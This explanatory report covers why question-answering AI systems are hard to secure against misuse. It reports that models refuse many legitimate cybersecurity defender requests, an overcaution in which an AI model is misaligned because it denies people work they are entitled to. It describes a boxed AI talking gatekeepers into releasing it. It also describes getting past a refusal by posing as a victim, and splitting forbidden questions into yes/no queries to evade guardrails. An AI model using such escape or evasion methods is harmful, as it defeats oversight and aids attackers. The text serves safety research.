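# Dangerous information from ordinary questions: why a capable question-answering system is hard to make safe against misuse

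## What is the worry about a system that only answers questions?

An AI system that only answers questions cannot build a bulldozer, but it can provide a complete design for one, with drawings of every part, the grades of steel, the order of assembly and the tests to run before anyone drives it. A firm with a workshop can then build the bulldozer from that answer. The firm supplies the labour and the metal, but the system has done most of the engineering.

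Writers on AI call a system an oracle if it can affect the world only by answering questions. The idea began as a proposal for making very powerful AI safer, since a machine that cannot move objects or connect to a network was thought to be able to do less damage than one that acts by itself. Today's chat assistants are close to oracles when they have no tools for browsing, running programs or sending messages.

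Nobody minds bulldozer designs. The concern is that the same exchange works for things people do mind, and it runs as a short chain:

1. Almost any task, including one that looks like an action, has a version in the form of a question.
2. A capable enough system answers that question correctly.
3. The person who asked acts on the answer.

If all of this holds, a system that only answers questions can still give someone who means harm much of what they need to cause it. They could get an engineering design, attack code or somebody's secret by asking a question in ordinary words.

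None of these steps is certain. The bulldozer example shows the weakness of the last one, because someone with perfect drawings but no workshop still can't build the machine. Someone who could have found the same drawings in a library has only saved an afternoon. Uplift is the usual term for how much more a person can do with the system than with the other means available, such as a web search. It can be almost zero for an alarming answer and large for a dull one that clears up the one step on which the person was stuck.

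The bulldozer is also dual-use, a term for knowledge or a request that can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. It can clear rubble after an earthquake or flatten a neighbour's house. The drawings are the same in both cases, and the request for them may be worded identically. This makes it hard to design a safeguard, which is any measure meant to stop a system from helping with harm. Withholding harmful designs, the obvious safeguard, works only if someone can tell which designs are harmful.

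### Where the idea comes from

According to *Oracle AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle AI". The objection that people would misuse such a system is about as old. On a mailing list in December 2005, Michael Wilson, who had been studying ways to build an oracle, called Bostrom's proposal to make one generally available "hopelessly naive". He thought misuse was unavoidable once the public knew about the machine, at least in the short time before "some fool" asked it how to build a self-improving AI for his own ends. But he thought an oracle would probably reduce risk if cautious, moral researchers built and used it in secret.

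Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, conceded much of this. He agreed that anyone who could question the oracle would be very powerful, and that access would have to be limited so that a terrorist couldn't ask for the best way to destroy the world. He still defended the idea because it seemed easier to specify the goal of answering a question (for example, giving the most accurate answer within five seconds, as a ten-page print-out) than the goal of remaking the world well. An unwise asker might ask something dangerous, but presumably the same person would otherwise build an unsafe, world-changing AI directly.

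That last argument holds for the people Bostrom had in mind, whichever group controlled the first general AI, whether a research institute, the Pentagon or the UN. It is much weaker for a member of the public, whose alternative to the oracle is a search engine.

For years afterwards, most of the argument concerned the machine's own goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a system has to search very hard to produce superhuman answers, and that this searching already amounts to pursuing a goal. He argued that a powerful searcher without human values is frightening even if its only goal is to answer questions. A reader raised the risk of misuse in a comment on the post, using an example the reader called silly. Even an oracle with friendly values could wreak havoc, the comment said, if someone with bad intentions asked it how to take over the world and got an answer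 that worked.

The fullest treatment is *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which proposes studying an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. It notes that the AI's owners could use it destructively, but most of the paper is about controlling the machine. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), helps to explain why the person asking the questions got so little attention. Armstrong argued that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe autonomous AI, and that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi "is not relevant for safe OAI" (Oracle AI). In his view, libertarians, communists and neo-Nazis would each want an autonomous AI to have different values, but they would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

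This seems right, or at least hard to dismiss, as a point about how hard such a system is to build. But it becomes a worry when we consider who might use the system, because one whose specification leaves out the difference between Hitler and Gandhi will answer both equally well.

### Controls on the questions

In considering what people should ask, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom separated predictions ("what would happen if") from problems ("how can we achieve"), and held that the answers to problems are more dangerous to know. The answer to a problem gives the asker a plan, which someone asking for a prediction must already have. The request for a bulldozer design is a problem in this sense. Limiting a system to predictions would not fully prevent misuse, since a patient person could propose one plan after another and ask what each would do, but it would leave more of the work to the asker.

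They also suggested ways to control the questions. The owners could publish a list of them in advance, require a nine-tenths vote in favour of a question, or attach a clause asking the machine not to answer if the answer would be very disruptive.

Publishing a list of questions for outsiders to review would only work if a small group had a few important questions, settled them beforehand, and outsiders had time to object. But people using a question-answering service decide what to ask next after reading the last answer, so they can't list their questions in advance. A public list would also expose users' medical and legal problems.

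The nine-tenths vote assumes that a committee is asking the questions. The rule is sensible for a committee because slightly more than a tenth of the voters can block a question, so a reckless majority cannot push it through as long as the cautious minority understands what it is voting on. A person using a chatbot alone doesn't need anyone else's approval to ask a question. If a company set up a panel to vote on questions for a service with a billion users, and each user asked one question a day, the panel would have to vote on more than eleven thousand questions a second.

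Of these ideas, the clause is the closest to current practice, in which companies train a model to refuse some requests. It is also the only one that would work for a large number of questions, since an operator could attach it to each one automatically. As written, however, it assumes that the asker wants it there, or at least shares the owner's idea of a bad outcome and only fails to foresee it. Its threshold is also odd for a public service, since a cheap cure for cancer might well count as very disruptive, while a method for breaking into one firm's payroll would not. The machine also cannot work out from the wording alone what an answer will lead to, because that depends on a person about whom it knows almost nothing.

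It would be unfair to hold much of this against the 2012 paper, which was written ten years before ChatGPT and concerned a single machine of superhuman intelligence with identifiable owners. Around the same time, the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, asked LessWrong's readers for suggestions in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, and one commenter objected to the premise. The commenter argued that the risk depends on the machine's design, goals, background knowledge and containment, as well as on the questions and what people do with the answers. These factors interact, the commenter said, so a question that is safe in one setting may be unsafe in another. The objection applies with more force to a service open to everybody, because what people do with the answers varies from one user to the next.

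All of these controls also need an owner who stands between the asker and the machine. An open-weight model, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run and alter it, has no such owner once people have downloaded it. Even for closed systems, assuming a single gatekeeper looks optimistic. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that building one oracle would presumably be evidence that more than one could exist. The paper also treats access as a concern separate from the AI's performance. It argues that any real oracle is a potentially powerful resource with limited capacity, so somebody has already made tradeoffs about which users it will serve.

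### Which information is dangerous

The usual term for this risk comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information, whether the information causes harm directly or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, so a machine that gave a would-be attacker a design that did not work would create no information hazard, although such errors would not be a reliable safeguard.

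Bostrom listed many types of information hazard, and a handful of them matter for question-answering. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or just the knowledge that something is possible, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs. Most people think of data hazards when they imagine a machine giving out dangerous information, and a filter that looks for blueprints and recipes would catch some of them. The filter would be less effective against a two-sentence answer that names the right approach to someone with the training to work out the rest.

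An attention hazard is easier to overlook, because the ideas and data are already public and the harm comes from pointing at them. Bostrom reasons that an adversary must search through countless ways of doing damage for the one that suits his aims, so anyone who narrows the search helps him. An AI system can therefore help an attacker even if, as a common defence holds, it only repeats what is on the internet. A system that reads fifty public documents and reports which three are worth the asker's time discloses no secret, but it saves him the work of finding them. How much this helps a real attacker is an empirical question that Bostrom's paper cannot settle. He expressly left aside how common and how serious such harms are, and how they compare with the benefits of the same information.

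Two further points in the paper complicate any safeguard. The first is enemy hazard, the risk that an enemy becomes stronger by obtaining information. Whether information is hazardous can depend on whose side one takes. A criminal's address is useful to the police, but the criminal would see its disclosure as a danger. If the same address went to a violent former husband, nearly everyone would see the danger. The hazard therefore often depends on who receives the answer, and a safeguard that inspects only the answer will miss it.

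Refusing to answer a question also gives the asker information. Bostrom observed that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Similarly, if a system discusses nine approaches freely but declines to discuss a tenth, the asker may infer that the tenth is valuable. The harm is probably small in most cases, but it is greatest when the asker is already comparing options.

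### Manipulation and misuse

The literature on oracles tends to treat two dangers as one. The first is that the machine has aims of its own and uses its answers to steer the people who read them. The second is that the machine answers honestly and a person uses the answer to do harm. This report is about the second danger, misuse. Bostrom's typology separates the two. An "information infrastructure misuse hazard" is the risk that a system that works exactly as specified will be used for harm, and his example is a government database that its builders use well but a later government misuses. An "artificial intelligence hazard" comes from the cognitive sophistication of the program itself, which might persuade someone to let it out of confinement.

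Manipulation has received most of the attention. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* treats social engineering as an oracle's most dangerous tool, and cites experiments in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper by text to let him out. The gatekeepers stood to win ten dollars if they refused, and he succeeded in three of five attempts. Five games with small stakes are weak evidence, but they show that a person who has promised not to give way can be persuaded to. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, likewise started from the premise that most oracles will be motivated to use the content of their answers to gain more control over the world.

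The remedies for manipulation do little about misuse, and some of them make it worse. Armstrong's 2013 paper recommends physical confinement, wiping the machine's memory after each run, and narrowing its output, perhaps to yes, no or undetermined. It also recommends checking a random sample of answers, chosen after the machine has given them, so that it cannot behave well only when it is being tested. Another proposal puts the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, on the reasoning that they are unlikely to give the same false answer. Narrowing the output would at least slow down all users, including malicious ones. The other measures make the answers more trustworthy, which also helps someone planning an attack. If three oracles agreed on a method, the attacker would not need to test it.

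The confusion persists partly because both dangers come through the system's answers. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports his point that people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended. It also reports his view that anyone planning to very tightly confine a "genie" (an AI that carries out commands) may do better to deny it the ability to act in the world and ask it for blueprints instead. Blueprints reduce the danger from the machine, since people can inspect them before building anything, but a user who wants to cause harm could misuse them.

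The most prominent recent revival of the idea is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would form theories about the world and answer questions, with training meant to leave it without goals. They acknowledged that its answers would still affect the world by informing users' decisions. They worried that an AI with goals could exploit this influence, so they sought to keep goals from emerging. Even if that worked completely, some users would have bad goals and could use the answers to pursue them.

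## Can every task really be put as a question?

The worry about oracles starts from the claim that almost any task can be put as a question. Taken literally, this is false, because an answer can't do physical work such as digging a ditch. It is more defensible to say that a person can put the thinking part of any task as a question and do the rest themselves. Thinking is nearly all of the work in some tasks but the easy part of others.

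### From tasks to questions

The simplest way to put a task as a question is to ask for instructions. "Replace the washer in this tap" becomes "How do I replace the washer in this tap?", and the asker does the work. The answer is almost as useful as having the job done, since most adults can use a spanner. A request for a heart bypass can be reworded just as easily, but an untrained person working from flawless instructions would still kill the patient.

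A request for an object can be rephrased as a question that asks for the object's description, as with the bulldozer. A complete description of a computer program, however, is the program itself, and the same is true of a contract, a mathematical proof or the text of a fraudulent email. Because nothing more has to be built, attack code is a more troubling answer than a mechanical drawing, other things being equal. Some physical objects fall in between, because machines can cut or print them directly from a design file.

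One answer can't cover a long project, such as running a shop for a year, because the plan has to change as things happen. But the asker can state the goal, describe everything that has happened so far, and ask what to do next. Then they do it, add the result to the description, and ask again.

In principle, any project can be put as a series of questions. Computer scientists call an agent's strategy a policy, a rule that takes the agent's goals and past observations and gives an action. The answer to "given this goal and this history, what is the best next action?" is what the rule gives in one particular case. A person who asks this at every step and always follows the answer acts just as the agent would, with the question-answering system doing the planning.

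Wiping a question-answering system's memory after each answer does not prevent its use as an agent, because the asker can supply the memory. The "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 would keep no memory between questions, but their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that anyone could turn it into an agent by including its outputs and new observations in the next question.

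A short program can also take the person's place, passing each answer to a web browser or a command line and returning the result to the model. Many of today's AI agents work roughly like this. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes how the uses of language models broadened from question answering to assistants and then to general-purpose agents. The models could already partly plan, and developers connected them to tools.

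### Ten tasks in one format

Some years earlier, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) tried out a modest version of the universality claim in *The Natural Language Decathlon*. They took ten language-processing tasks that usually had their own datasets and methods, including translation, summarising, judging whether a film review is positive, and keeping track of what a customer wants from a restaurant. They rewrote every example as a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the context was an English sentence and the question was "What is the translation from English to German?" Another task asked for a translation from English into SQL, a language for querying databases, so the right answer was working code.

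One neural network then learned all ten tasks, with no component reserved for any of them. McCann and colleagues described its performance as comparable to that of ten copies trained separately. That seems generous, because in their results the best jointly trained version did worse than the separate copies on seven of the ten tasks. In translation, it scored 13.7 on a standard hundred-point scale, compared with 25.5 for the separate copy. It did better on the other three tasks, most of all in picking out kinds of fact absent from its training, where it scored 34.7 compared with 15.6.

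All ten tasks could be put as questions, but that did not make the network good at them. The claim that every task can be put as a question is about what people can ask, not whether a system can answer. The 2018 scores no longer show what systems can answer, since an ordinary chat assistant now does all ten tasks through the same text box.

In *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) argued that question answering is a format for posing problems rather than a kind of task. They compared "What is 2 + 3?", "What's the fastest route to the hospital?" and "Who killed JFK?", and found that the questions had little in common except the question mark. People can ask an arbitrarily large range of things in this format. This supports the claim that every task can be put as a question, but only as a claim about format. If the format can hold anything,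 then "it only answers questions" describes the form of a system's output and places no limit on the content.

Gardner and colleagues also offered a test that helps show what a real limit would be. If a designer could replace every question with a number without changing the task, the system does not need to understand questions. A ticket machine with forty numbered enquiries is such a system. It answers questions, but nobody can get a bulldozer design from it, because its owner has read all forty. The worry about misuse applies to systems that can understand a question nobody has listed.

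### Why short answers do not help much

Since a design or a program is a long answer, one might try allowing only very short answers, such as yes or no. Gardner and colleagues point out that an open question is hard to put into a yes, no or maybe form without losing information. But a series of yes-or-no questions can recover the information that a single one loses.

Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of remaining possibilities, so *n* answers can distinguish 2ⁿ of them, and twenty can distinguish 1,048,576. Someone looking for one name in an alphabetical list of a million can ask whether it comes before the middle entry, discard half the list and repeat. A long text, such as a ten-page design, might have 18,000 characters. If there are 32 possible characters, identifying each one takes five questions, or 90,000 for the whole text. A person would give up, but a script that asked ten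 questions a second would finish in two and a half hours.

Many different designs may be correct, so if the system answered the first question about one design and the second about another, the asker would end up with gibberish. Complexity theorists avoid this with a technique called a search-to-decision reduction. The asker builds one solution a piece at a time, and at each step asks only whether the pieces chosen so far can still lead to a complete solution.

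A small logical formula shows how it works. Take three statements, A, B and C, each of which may be true or false, and this formula:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

The formula is true when at least one of A and B is true, C is true if A is, and B and C are not both true. The asker wants values for A, B and C that make the formula true, but the oracle answers only yes or no.

1. Do any values make the formula true? Yes, so a solution exists.
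2. Is there a solution in which A is true? Yes, so the asker settles on A being true.
3. Is there a solution in which A and B are both true? No, because A requires C and B rules it out. The asker already knows that some solution has A true, so in that solution B must be false.
4. Is there a solution in which A is true, B is false and C is true? Yes.

After four questions, the asker has a full solution and can check it by putting the values into the formula. This saves little work here, since three statements allow only eight combinations. In general, a formula with *n* statements takes *n* + 1 questions. With a hundred statements, the asker needs 101 questions to find a solution among about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and can still check it almost at once without knowing how the oracle found it.

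The same technique works on text if the asker repeatedly asks whether any correct design begins with the words found so far. But "correct" needs a definite meaning, which it has for a program that must pass a fixed set of tests but not quite for a persuasive speech. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already noted in 2012 that complex questions can be broken down into yes/no ones. The formula shows how few questions this can take.

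Restricting the answers still makes sense against a different danger, that the machine will manipulate its way out of confinement. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a version of the 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke, proposes a "low-bandwidth" oracle to prevent this. They assume that the machine is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and that at least one message it could send would get it released. Their defence is a fixed list of permitted answers that contains no such message. The people in charge might estimate the length of the shortest message that would work and permit only shorter ones, or in the extreme case permit only yes and no, which would leave the machine little room to persuade anyone.

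Armstrong and O'Rorke also saw that short answers can be combined into a longer message. Suppose the longest message that seems safe is five bits, which allows 32 answers, but the question has 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could supply five bits each, but if nobody can check either half separately, each oracle could send half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions that break down into small parts, with people verifying each answer before moving to the next.

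None of this stops a malicious asker, who is not trying to free the machine. The system is permitted to answer a truthful "yes" to "will this version work?" Splitting a question into small parts and verifying each one also helps somebody extract a forbidden design. Short answers do slow such a person down, and they leave a record of thousands of questions instead of one. That only helps if somebody reads the record, or if a limit on the number of questions stops the asker before they learn too much.

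### What the asker has to supply

So far the asker has known what to ask. *Asking Precise Questions*, a post on LessWrong, describes an imaginary box that is as smart as a million Einsteins cooperating for a century on each question, but can solve only precisely specified problems. Its user cannot tell it to analyse the result of an experiment, but can ask for the ten parameter values that best explain the data. The user also cannot ask for a program that plays Go well, but can ask for one that beats a particular opponent despite a nine-stone handicap. In general, the user writes a program that scores possible solutions, and the box looks for a solution with the highest possible score.

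The author doubted that a single question to this box would solve any real problem facing humanity. In the comments, one reader remembered a science-fiction story in which a traveller learns from an oracle only that someone who knows precisely what to ask already knows most of the answer. Another suspected that this stops being true at some point, because the answers to precise questions let people describe more things precisely. The author similarly argued that if a box accepts any number of questions, the early ones can help to formulate the later ones.

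Language models have also weakened this limit by accepting vague questions. Someone who doesn't know what to ask can describe their goal and ask the model for the right question. Harmful aims may also be easier to specify than good ones. For example, it is easier to write a scoring program for "the lock opens" than for "people live well". One commenter made the more sweeping claim that the box could easily help to destroy the world but would not help to save it.

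The asker also has to recognise a right answer. With the logical formula this takes seconds, and with software it may take an afternoon of testing. With a new kind of bridge, the only conclusive test may be to build it. A beginner who receives ten plausible answers, one of them right, may be hardly better off than before. Even a correct answer can be hard to use if nobody understands it. According to another comment on the post, the first proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, relied heavily on automated systems, and it took about two years for someone to present a version people could understand.

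Sometimes the answer depends on a measurement that nobody has made. More computing power would bring Scientist AI closer to the best estimate that its data allow, but Bengio and colleagues note that some aspects of the world may stay hidden without more and better data. When used for research, their system would propose the experiments that best distinguish between competing theories, and people would run them and return the results. Armstrong and O'Rorke found the same limit in a design where the system occasionally gives an answer that nobody reads, has it scored automatically, and learns from the score. They say such a system can usefully answer whether a medical treatment will work only if someone actually tests the treatment on those occasions.

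This limits a single answer more than a series of answers. The asker can ask what to measure, measure it, and report back, as in the loop that turns an oracle into a planner. They still need the instruments, the time, and any manual skills the work requires that can't be learned from text.

### Tool AI and Scientist AI

Like an oracle, a "tool AI" would answer and never act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for this kind of system in a 2012 LessWrong post called *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He thought the institute, which was worried about powerful AI agents, had neglected this alternative. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route, displays it and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it, whereas an agent would work out the same route and start driving.

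That difference matters if the danger comes from the machine's decisions, but not if it comes from the driver's, because the map shows the route to a victim's house as well as it shows any other.

Scientist AI is a more exact design with the same division of labour. Bengio and colleagues break agency down into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), and argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers of a rogue AI. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and limits the affordances to computing probabilities. In its basic form, it takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. This is close to a yes/no oracle that also reports how sure it is, and an asker could exploit it in much the same way, by submitting many versions of a plan and keeping whichever scores best.

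An outside review, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), describes the proposal as a bet on channelling growing capability into explanation and prediction, which should reduce exposure to deception and power-seeking. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, predicts that the system would fall into the same alignment failures as agents do. Even if the approach works, an excellent explanation is often exactly what a person planning harm lacks. Explaining is also close to designing. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that if Scientist AI is feasible, so is an "Engineer AI" that discusses the requirements for a device with the user and proves that the device is safe enough.

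Bengio and colleagues say that Scientist AI is meant to prevent accidental loss of control, and that preventing misuse takes further measures. A user could, for example, use it to design biological weapons or write tailored propaganda to influence an election. They also warn that someone could turn it into an unguarded agent, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carrying out the answers.

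Their main technical remedy is a second copy of the system, used as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that a question or answer leads to harm, and the operator would withhold the answer if the estimate exceeded a threshold. If a safety rule is ambiguous, the guardrail would check the output against every plausible reading and flag it if it probably broke any of them. The guardrail would also have to be at least as capable as the system it guards. They stress that technical solutions alone cannot deal with these risks, and also call for legislation and international treaties.

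The guardrail seems worth having, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the design. Scientist AI treats every question as if it were the first, and a guardrail that worked the same way would judge each question in isolation. It could probably catch someone who was building up a forbidden design word by word, because each question would contain the text so far. It would be less likely to catch someone who split the work into questions with no references to one another. The operator could give the guardrail the user's whole history, but then the protection would depend partly on how the operator ran the service.

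More recent work on the design has focused on the machine's own honesty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from Bengio's team at the nonprofit LawZero, offers a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument relies partly on a conjecture, not yet formally established for specific scenarios, that dangerous predictors are rare among those that perform about equally well in training. It also covers only misalignment that arises from the predictor itself. According to LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the system could cause serious harm only by being dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers. This is plausible for harm that the machine causes on its own, but a malicious user needs honest answers to do harm.

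LawZero puts its protection against risky answers outside the predictor. Separate code handles actions such as web searches, and a guardrail withholds any answer it classifies as too risky. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a paper on a related kind of oracle, calls the two parts a Predictor and a Scaffold, where the Scaffold selects which outputs to use. Anyone who obtained the Predictor without the Scaffold would get answers with no guardrail. The LawZero team also lists safety cases for agents built on a trusted Predictor among its open problems, so the designers are also considering turning this oracle into an agent.

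## Can a system help the well-meaning without helping the ill-meaning?

A harmless request and a harmful one can be worded identically, so a guardrail can't tell them apart from the text alone. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react when chatbots refuse them, pairs questions with two possible motives. One question is how to make a fire without matches. The person asking might be preparing for a camping trip, or planning to commit a crime in a remote area and burn the evidence.

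In other cases, well-meaning and ill-meaning people word their requests differently, but only by choice. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Ida Mattsson and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy by saying things to her, and asked for strategies. The model declined. They then wrote as the target, saying they suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them and asking what strategies to expect and how to spot them. This time the model gave a list, which included undermining someone in front of others, for example by correcting them in public over small things. A bully could get the same list by posing as the target.

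They also asked the model for an answer that would help this person only if the person was sincere. The model replied that no answer works only for sincere people, but that it could get close by writing from the target's side and leaving out what a bully would want. It recommended keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager. This advice seems more useful to a target than to a bully. But the safer answer leaves out the list of tactics, which a target may need if they can't yet tell whether the remarks are deliberate.

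### When defenders sound like attackers

Three prompts to one model are weak evidence, but larger studies have found the same difficulty. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models tested refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 30.5% for requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% for the rest. Defenders can hardly avoid these words, since they have to discuss an attack to stop it.

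Explaining the purpose didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of the requests in which students mentioned that they were defenders or taking part in an authorised exercise, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed only these statements from the refused requests, the rate for this group fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them falsely. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the distrust is reasonable, because anyone can type "I'm on the defending team".

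In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested twenty models, several of them newer, on 115 tasks. They wrote a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of each task, then reworded the ambiguous version four times without changing its meaning. On average, a model answered all five ambiguous wordings safely for only 53% of tasks and all five unsafely for 21%. For the other 25%, whether it answered safely depended on the wording.

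Another model graded these answers, and on ambiguous requests its harm ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.78 on a 0-to-3 scale. The people differed from one another by 0.56, so part of the problem is that people don't agree on how harmful these answers are.

Better training should make models more consistent, but it can't help a model tell apart two people who send the same words if those words are all it has. There might still be an answer that is useful to the target and useless to the bully. Mattsson and colleagues investigated whether such an answer must exist.

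### A defender, an attacker and an adviser

The model is a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. Each side chooses one of its options without seeing the other's choice, and a table that both players know gives the result of every pair of choices. The players have limited computing power and may be unable to work out how best to play. An AI without that limit can work it out, and gives advice that both players can read.

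A small example shows exactly what "how best to play" means. Each night a guard can watch either the north door or the south door of a warehouse. The goods behind the north door are worth 3 and those behind the south door are worth 1. A robber picks one door and takes the goods behind it if she isn't watching it. If she always watches the north door, he will always go south and take 1. If she instead watches the north door on three nights out of four, chosen at random, he gets 3 a quarter of the time by going north, or 1 three quarters of the time by going south. Either way she loses 0.75 on average, and no other plan guarantees her a smaller average loss. The robber's best plan is to go north a quarter of the time, chosen at random, which earns him an average of 0.75 whichever door she watches.

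The main result, Theorem 2, is that the following three things cannot all be true:

1. In every game, the advice lets the defender compute her best strategy.
2. In at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to compute his.
3. Both players get the same advice, along with everything they need to understand it.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve any problem the defender can, as well as systems of linear equations and problems of similar difficulty. If he can't find his best strategy without help, any two of the three conditions can hold together. The AI could give up the third condition by telling only the defender the strategy, the second by publishing it, or the first by staying silent.

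### Why her strategy gives away his

In a large game, the hard part is finding out which options are worth using at all. With fifty options there are about 10¹⁵ possible combinations to consider. But once the attacker has the defender's best strategy, he can find his own in a few steps:

1. He works out how well each of his options would do against her strategy, and keeps those that do best. The robber finds that both doors earn him 0.75, so he keeps both.
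2. He looks for a mixture of these options that makes the defender's own options equally good for her. If the robber goes north with probability *q*, the guard loses 1 − *q* on average by watching the north door and 3*q* by watching the south door.
3. He sets these equal and solves the equation. Here 1 − *q* = 3*q*, so *q* is a quarter.

Larger games give more equations, but the equations have exactly one solution in almost every game. The exceptions are games with coincidental ties in the table, and a tiny random change to the payoffs removes the ties.

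Computing a best strategy from scratch is "hard" here only in the sense that many processors working in parallel probably can't speed it up much. An ordinary computer can still do it in reasonable time. Solving linear equations doesn't have this limitation on parallel speedup. In practice, a laptop can solve games of this kind with thousands of options, so it is somewhat artificial to assume an attacker would need the AI's help with one.

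Mattsson and colleagues therefore add a game that contains a harder problem. The defender divides resources of various strengths between two targets, and the attacker attacks one target with a force equal to half of her total strength. How often he should attack each target depends on whether her resources can be split into two groups of equal strength, and no known method answers this quickly for every long list of numbers. He should attack the first target two thirds of the time if an equal split exists and half the time if it doesn't. The defender's best strategy uses an equal split whenever one exists, so an attacker who reads it can tell whether there is one just by adding up the numbers.

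The theorem is weaker than it may sound. It rules out only perfection, because the first condition requires the best possible advice in every game, while the second is met if an attacker fails in a single game. It leaves open how much harm a system could avoid by being slightly less helpful.

The other weakness is that public advice protects only the defenders who follow it. In a zero-sum game, a defender who follows her best strategy gets her guaranteed result whatever the attacker knows. The guard who watches the north door on three nights out of four loses 0.75 on average even if the robber has read the same page. The robber gains from the page only against a guard who hasn't read it or doesn't follow it. So public advice is most dangerous to people who never asked for it, and they seem to be the usual victims of misuse. For example, a bully's target has probably not asked a chatbot for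 a list of the bully's tactics.

### Facts that only one side can use

The second model limits the players' information instead of their computing power. A treasure lies in one of two places, with equal probability, and each player searches one of them. A player who finds it alone gets all of it, and if both find it they get half each. Without advice, each side expects 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always finds it. The attacker guesses correctly half the time, so she gets half the treasure in those cases and all of it in the others, an average of 3/4. Public advice can't help her in this game, because if the AI tells both players where the treasure is, they always split it and she gets 1/2 again.

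But this depends on both players being able to use the fact equally well. Mattsson and colleagues also describe a game with four equally likely situations, in which the defender's choice alone decides the outcome in two and the attacker's choice alone decides it in the other two. For example, a shopkeeper may have to choose between two locks, one of which is faulty, or a burglar may have to choose between two windows, one of which is unlatched. If the AI always reveals everything to both of them, the shopkeeper wins whenever the lock matters and the burglar wins whenever the window matters, so she wins half the time on average. Suppose the AI instead names the faulty lock but gives the same uninformative message whenever the window matters, and the burglar still reads every message. The shopkeeper wins all the lock cases and, because the burglar has to guess, half the window cases, so she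 wins 3/4 of the time on average.

This is the strongest reason for optimism in the paper. The AI doesn't need to know who is reading, but it does need to know which facts each side could use, which is easy with four situations and much harder with a question about chemistry. Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof that computing how much public messages can help a defender is intractable in general, even in a restricted class of security games.

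Selective silence can also backfire, because refusing to answer reveals information, as Bostrom pointed out. In another of their games, which is not zero-sum, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who doesn't know which makes a minor attack, and she scores 2. If an AI on her side can prove that she is strong, it will do so whenever she is, because the attacker then leaves her alone and she scores 3. But when the AI is silent, the attacker can infer that she is weak, so he launches a major attack and she scores −10. Her average falls from 2 to −3.5. The payoffs are obviously chosen to make the point. The AI could also avoid the loss by committing in advance never to comment on her strength, but a system that decides case by case can't make that commitment.

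### Does real knowledge favour attack or defence?

Unlike the treasure, which is worth the same to whoever finds it, much real knowledge helps one side more than the other. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research does more to prevent misuse than to enable it. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model. In 2019, OpenAI at first released only part of it because the company feared misuse. Critics argued that openness helps defenders, an argument they often borrowed from computer security.

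Shevlane and Dafoe agreed that the argument for publishing flaws works well for software, because of how software flaws are found and fixed. Attackers may well find a flaw by themselves, so publishing it helps them less than it seems to. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Some viruses have no vaccine. In the 1960s, publishing centrifuge designs for enriching uranium would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone survive them.

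Shevlane and Dafoe judged that the weaknesses AI research exposes are often hard to fix, like those in locks, rather than easy to patch, like those in software. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

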